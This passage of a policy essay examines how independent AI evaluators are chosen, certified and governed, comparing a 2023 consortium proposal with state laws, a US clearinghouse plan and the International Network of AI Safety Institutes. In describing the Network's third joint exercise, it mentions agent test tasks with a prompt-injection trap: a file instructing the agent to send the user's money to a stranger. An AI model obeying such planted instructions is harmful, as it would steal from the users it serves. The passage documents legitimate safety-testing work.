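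He also notes that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026, had received an investment from Anthropic the year before. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could continue as an assessor.

These cases show ties and gaps in the rules, but they don't show that any findings were altered. The only response Bak-Coleman mentions is that people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1 after his first post, which prompted his second. If a consortium assigned evaluators, they would no longer have to fear not being invited back, but this would do little about shared donors or job offers. The consortium would need its own conflict-of-interest rules for those, stricter than AEF-1's and enforced by people from outside the field, which is very small.

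### Certification without assignment

American states have started to approve evaluators by law. According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five "independent verification organisations" in a pilot scheme, and their certification would help companies in court but not fully protect them from liability. The pilot is the closest scheme so far to a limited set of certificates for evaluators. However, the legal benefit goes to the developer, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

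California passed SB 813 in September 2026. The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to act on how evaluators are selected and regulated, and requires them to have shown expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers.

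An essay in AI Frontiers objects that, under schemes of this kind, developers would typically still select and pay the organisations that certify them. Willow would therefore keep its advantage. The essay instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. In the Heron example, an insurer that expected to pay more than $40 million for each missed danger would have a reason to insist on Granite. But some societal-scale harms could far exceed what an insurer is able to pay.

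Auditors have complained about the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September, which calls for outside audits. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Both writers work in auditing and could profit from stricter rules, but they describe the same race to the bottom that the consortium was meant to prevent.

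The closest successor to the 2023 design is a proposed federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh describe it in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

| | Consortium (2023) | Clearinghouse (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | An international body whose members include developers and evaluators | A US federal body with direct oversight of auditing firms |
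| Who assigns evaluators | The consortium, according to their strengths | The clearinghouse, as a neutral intermediary |
| How evaluators qualify | A limited number of certificates for each type of risk | Formal accreditation with minimum benchmarks and standards |
| Who pays | Undecided: developers, governments or both | Companies that opt in to a fee scheme |
| How the field grows | Competition for certificates, with academics as a reserve | Stable funding for new auditing firms |

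The clearinghouse avoids the conflict of interest in having developers as members, and it encourages new auditors, whereas the consortium would limit their number. Its opt-in fees are a weakness because developers have less reason to opt in when they have more to hide. It would also be an American body, so a developer in another country could still choose its own evaluator.

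## The consortium among international bodies, and the network that governments built

An American clearinghouse could not assign evaluators to a developer in Paris or Shanghai. In 2023, several groups of researchers proposed international bodies that might cover developers everywhere. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* compares its plan with theirs.

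Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would have to meet agreed safety standards to keep its access to the international AI market. If Heron's home country let the model skip its tests, AI companies there could lose their customers abroad. The organization would not write the safety standards itself. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested that the consortium could write them and handle certification and inspection. The two plans complement each other because the consortium lacks a penalty like the loss of market access.

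Lewis Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions. The consortium most resembles their Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards and monitor compliance. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sorted proposals into seven types, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the consortium would do at least part of the work of six. They said it would directly embody the enforcement of standards, but later listed weak enforcement among the ways it might fail.

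Gruetzemacher and his co-authors thought the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) was the best example among existing bodies. This United Nations agency employs auditors who check its member countries' aviation systems, so the auditors and those they audit belong to the same body. But ICAO audits states that have signed a treaty, which makes it a better model for Trager's plan than for a consortium of companies. The same is true of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs nuclear inspectors.

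Gruetzemacher and co-authors also considered a lighter alternative, a commission modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does no research of its own but assesses existing research for governments. The commission would advise policymakers on new AI risks and suitable tests, though the authors doubted that advice alone could prevent extreme risks. The IPCC is also slow. According to Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, representatives of 195 states approve its summaries line by line, and the process typically takes five to seven years. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues recommended a separate annual report on advanced AI, and named the emerging network of government AI safety institutes as one of three possible hosts.

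### How the Network developed

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, which governments released at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Six months later, ten institutes and government offices met in San Francisco to launch the network. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

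The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out four areas of work. Members planned to advance research on AI's risks and capabilities, develop common practices for testing, find shared ways to interpret test results, and help countries at every level of development take part. In each area, they qualified their plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement does not oblige any member to share a result, test a particular model or follow the Network's advice.

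In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which no longer included the word "safety". Britain became the network's coordinator. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents sound measurement largely as a way to build the public trust needed for wider use of AI.

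Two months later the Network published eight points of agreement, which appear in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain their results are. They had not settled how much to disclose about dangerous abilities, or how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had thought reporting standards might be the most urgent of all.

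The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, along with people from industry and civil society. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members as at the launch and says the Network would next give particular attention to agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools.

### Three joint tests

The Network's members have tested models together three times. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* dates the first two exercises, which were meant to improve testing methods, to November 2024 and February 2025. The second focused on better ways to evaluate language models across the world's languages, according to Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*.

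The third exercise, from July 2025, tested AI agents, and every member except the United States took part. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cyberattack skills (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

Singapore's strand had 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks. Most came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. The institutes translated the English originals into eight languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a task that required the agent to read a file containing an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

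A large closed model and a smaller, openly released one attempted the tasks. Their tools were simulated, so mistakes could not hurt anyone, but this also made the tests less realistic. Two other models graded the agents' work, and then human annotators graded it too.

An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it but failed an innocent task if it refused outright, so a single score combines several kinds of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 100 tasks are malicious and 60 are innocent. An agent that refuses everything scores 40%. An agent that carries out every malicious request but handles 40 of the innocent ones safely also scores 40%, and is far more dangerous. Seah and colleagues avoided this confusion by also recording how each agent failed.

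They treated the agents' scores as less important than the lessons about method, and identified the four models only by letter. They learned that translating the tools' code took more judgement than translating the tasks, because testers had to decide which parts programmers in each country would write in their own language. They also learned that tools simulated by a language model could respond differently each time, which would have made comparisons between languages unreliable, so the testers wrote fixed versions by hand.

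The most important question for future testing was whether models can replace human graders. The second exercise had used one model as a grader, and the third used two so that the institutes could compare them. The institutes counted how often each model disagreed with the human annotators about whether an agent had passed. But the annotators could consult the models' verdicts while making their own, which may have led some of them to agree with the models and made the models look more reliable than they were.

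Singapore ran the main tests in its strand, while France and South Korea ran variations. The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Adan and colleagues examined each member's role in all three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from annotating results to designing tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. In November 2026 they still counted only three published exercises, which suggests the Network had published no new one for more than a year.

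These exercises helped governments learn how to test, whereas the consortium's evaluators would have tested particular systems and recommended whether to approve them.

### The first guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for independent evaluators in July 2026. The guidance, *Best Practice*, covers automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers, often using another language model. It assumes that evaluators will use existing tests and explains how to choose and run them.

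Much of the advice is about how scores can mislead. If all the best models get nearly full marks, the test no longer separates them. A model that saw the questions in training may do better than it would on new ones. Poor prompts can hide an ability, so evaluators may need to adjust them until the model understands the task or stops refusing it. Evaluators should also check automatic grades against human judgement on a representative sample. The Network warns that automation can tempt them to measure whatever a machine can easily score. A similar problem led Gruetzemacher and co-authors to prefer human testers in their 2023 proposal.

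The guidance leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also omits studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task, the design of new tests, and the interpretation of results, even though shared interpretation was one of the Network's four original aims. The Network chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them.

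That is a sensible place to begin, but it mostly helps with the easier part of the 2023 plan. Existing tests could help screen a fringe system such as Wren for known dangers, but the continuous search for unknown dangers in Heron would depend on red teaming and new tests.

### The two bodies compared

| | Consortium (proposed in 2023) | Network (as of late 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | AI developers and independent evaluators, perhaps with a passive role for those with conflicts of interest | Institutes and offices of nine countries and the European Union |
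| Who tests | Independent evaluators chosen by the consortium | Member institutes, in occasional joint exercises |
| Standards | Founders agree on the first ones, and evaluations produce the rest | Voluntary guidance, so far on automated tests |
| Certification | A limited number of certificates for each risk | None |
| Coordinated response | Alerts and joint action such as a pause, but nobody with clear power to order it | No procedure in its mission statement or guidance |
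| Advice to regulators | On assessing risks and checking evaluators' competence | Members advise their own governments and share methods |
| Funding | Undecided: developers, governments or both | No common fund in the mission statement |
| Reach beyond rich countries | Experts and officials from the Global South in its governance | Kenya is a member, and joint tests cover languages such as Kiswahili and Telugu |

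The Network is strongest on shared methods and weakest on certification and response. Rules for evaluators' independence have come from American states and from evaluators themselves, through the AI Evaluator Forum, rather than from the Network.

Governments outside the Network's framework are also developing ways to respond to dangerous findings. In September 2026 Axios reported, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the US and China would hold talks on AI and that the US had announced a channel for AI incidents. The channel could carry a warning to China, a major AI power that does not belong to the Network. But it would link two governments, while the consortium's alert was meant to reach developers and evaluators as well.

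A broader attempt followed on 9 November 2026, when nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to sharing information about serious incidents. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, much like the forum evaluators lacked in 2023. Developers promised to be able to shut down their own models, even during training.

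The signatories recognised that the Network could help make evaluations comparable, but did not put it in charge of the response. They agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for joint action would help, which falls well short of coordinated pausing. Only four of the Network's ten members signed (Britain, Canada, France and Japan), and the United States was not among them.

### Authority and independence

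Unlike a private consortium, governments can pass laws that force a developer to submit to tests, and they have secret information that some tests require. Suppose Heron produces instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. Judging whether they would work may require knowledge from classified weapons research. A government institute can ask officials who have that knowledge, while an outside evaluator may not know what to ask. But the Network's members share results only when they consider it appropriate, so other countries might never learn the answer.

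Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw close ties to a state as a weakness. They argued that a consortium free of national security restrictions and citizenship rules could recruit worldwide, while foreign researchers would have reason to avoid a body that served one country's ambitions. They also expected the consortium to share some information more freely than a government agency could.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the American centre in the Network has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear politics could alter or mute its findings. Others argue that closeness to the president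 could bring the centre more influence and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

American work still contributes to the Network. NIST, the US standards agency, announced the Network's points of agreement in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and the July guidance builds on one of NIST's own documents. The other nine members carried out the agents exercise without the United States. A network of institutes therefore has some protection against political trouble in any one country, although each institute remains vulnerable to its own government.

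A consortium would avoid that pressure, but it might depend on developers for money and access. Governments are better placed to run tests that require secret information or legal powers. A consortium would be better placed to publish findings that embarrass a government, provided its funding also left it free to publish findings that embarrass developers.

### How such bodies fail

Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the consortium could be unable to enforce its standards if it worked badly with regulators, seemed to serve mainly the West or the rich world, or fell behind the industry in expertise. The Network faces the same three dangers.

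The Network's members should find it easier to work with regulators because they are part of government, but nobody has to follow its guidance. Most come from rich countries, and none from China, India or Latin America. Kenya has gained a larger role in designing tests, but Adan and colleagues warn that wider participation can deepen dependence if others still control the models and computing power. As for expertise, the Network took 20 months to issue its first guidance, which left out AI agents even though members had tested them together a year earlier.

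The Network's loose wording also makes it hard to spot the free riders whom Gruetzemacher and co-authors feared, because a member can decide that sharing a result is not appropriate. The United States was absent from the third exercise, but its standards agency supplied much of the groundwork for the guidance, so it was not clearly free riding. Too much dependence on one member may be a more serious problem. Britain coordinates the Network, led the cybersecurity tests and has far more money for its institute than the United States does. If a future British government lost interest, the other members would have a lot to replace.

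The political scientist Julia Gray calls international organisations "zombies" when they survive without making progress on their mandates. Her two main causes, as reported in the consortium paper, are the loss of talented staff and member states that turn the organisation to their own political ends. The American centre shows signs of both, but the Network as a whole does not fit the description, since it published its first guidance in 2026 and plans more. However, its new emphasis on measurement sets an easier goal, which the Network could meet in full while dangerous systems continued to be released.

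Other organisations cease to exist because of a war or an economic crisis, or because they stay small and never develop strong central governance. The latter looks like the more immediate danger for the Network, which has a coordinator instead of a central authority and gained no members between its launch and July 2026. The Paris signatories include Bahrain, Norway and Sierra Leone, which are not represented in the Network either directly or through the European Union.
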